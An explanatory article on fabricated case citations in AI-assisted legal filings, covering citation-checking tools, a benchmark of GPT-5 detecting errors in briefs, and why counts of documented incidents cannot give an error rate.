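Software can easily test whether a case exists. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers a free tool that checks citations against more than 18 million in its CourtListener database. But *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that the tool can't determine whether a case supports the claim it is cited for. Such a tool would have caught the fake cases in *Mata* but found nothing wrong with the real ones in *Farris*.

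Liu and colleagues tested whether models could find altered quotations, misrepresented cases and wrong page references in legal writing. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022 and inserted errors into half of them. They also added 300 model-written statements of what a case had held. GPT-5, working as an agent with access to legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors, including 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misrepresented cases and 53% of the wrong page references. An altered quotation may be hard for a person to notice, but software can compare it with the original word for word. Page references were harder partly because page numbers weren't always freely available.

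The agent also raised many false alarms. Its recall and its F1 of 55.0% imply a precision of about 41%, so around three in five warnings were wrong. That share would probably be even larger in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors than the test did. A lawyer would still have to read the cases, and might start to ignore the warnings. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may do better.

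### Why the cases give no error rate

The decisions prove that authorities invented by language models reach courts and that the people who were supposed to catch them did not, but they can't show how often this happens. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, a ratio of one in 42,000. This ratio is a poor measure of how often AI-written filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many of the 40 million cases included a filing written with AI, and the 955 include only errors that a court noticed and discussed.

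The number of entries depends on at least four things: how many filings involve AI, how many of those contain a false authority, how many of the errors somebody notices, and how many of those lead to a decision that Charlotin finds. With invented numbers, the count might develop like this:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Share with a false authority | 2% | 1% |
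| Share of those errors that someone notices | 25% | 40% |
| Share of those that enter the database | 50% | 60% |
| Entries | 250 | 720 |

The number of entries almost triples even though the error rate has halved. The database could therefore have grown rapidly in 2025 and 2026 whether models got better, got worse or stayed the same. AI use certainly grew. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers also learned to look for fake cases, and people began sending them to Charlotin.

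The same reasoning applies to the apparent fall in 2026. If use kept growing while the number of decisions fell, either fewer AI-assisted filings contained detectable errors or courts wrote about fewer of them. Better models or more careful users would explain the first. But judges may also have stopped discussing every fake citation at length. In 2025 Charlotin suspected there were many more cases than the database showed, because courts and parties found them embarrassing.

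Models could also be making fewer obvious errors and more subtle ones. Hicks describes tests by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A brief with these faults could damage a client's case without producing an entry in the database.

To measure the real rate, researchers would have to draw filings at random, find out which ones involved AI and check every citation, including those nobody had challenged. They would also need to compare the results with filings from before language models, because lawyers make mistakes without AI too. When Liu and colleagues ran their agent on older briefs to state supreme courts, it found several citation errors that no language model could have caused.
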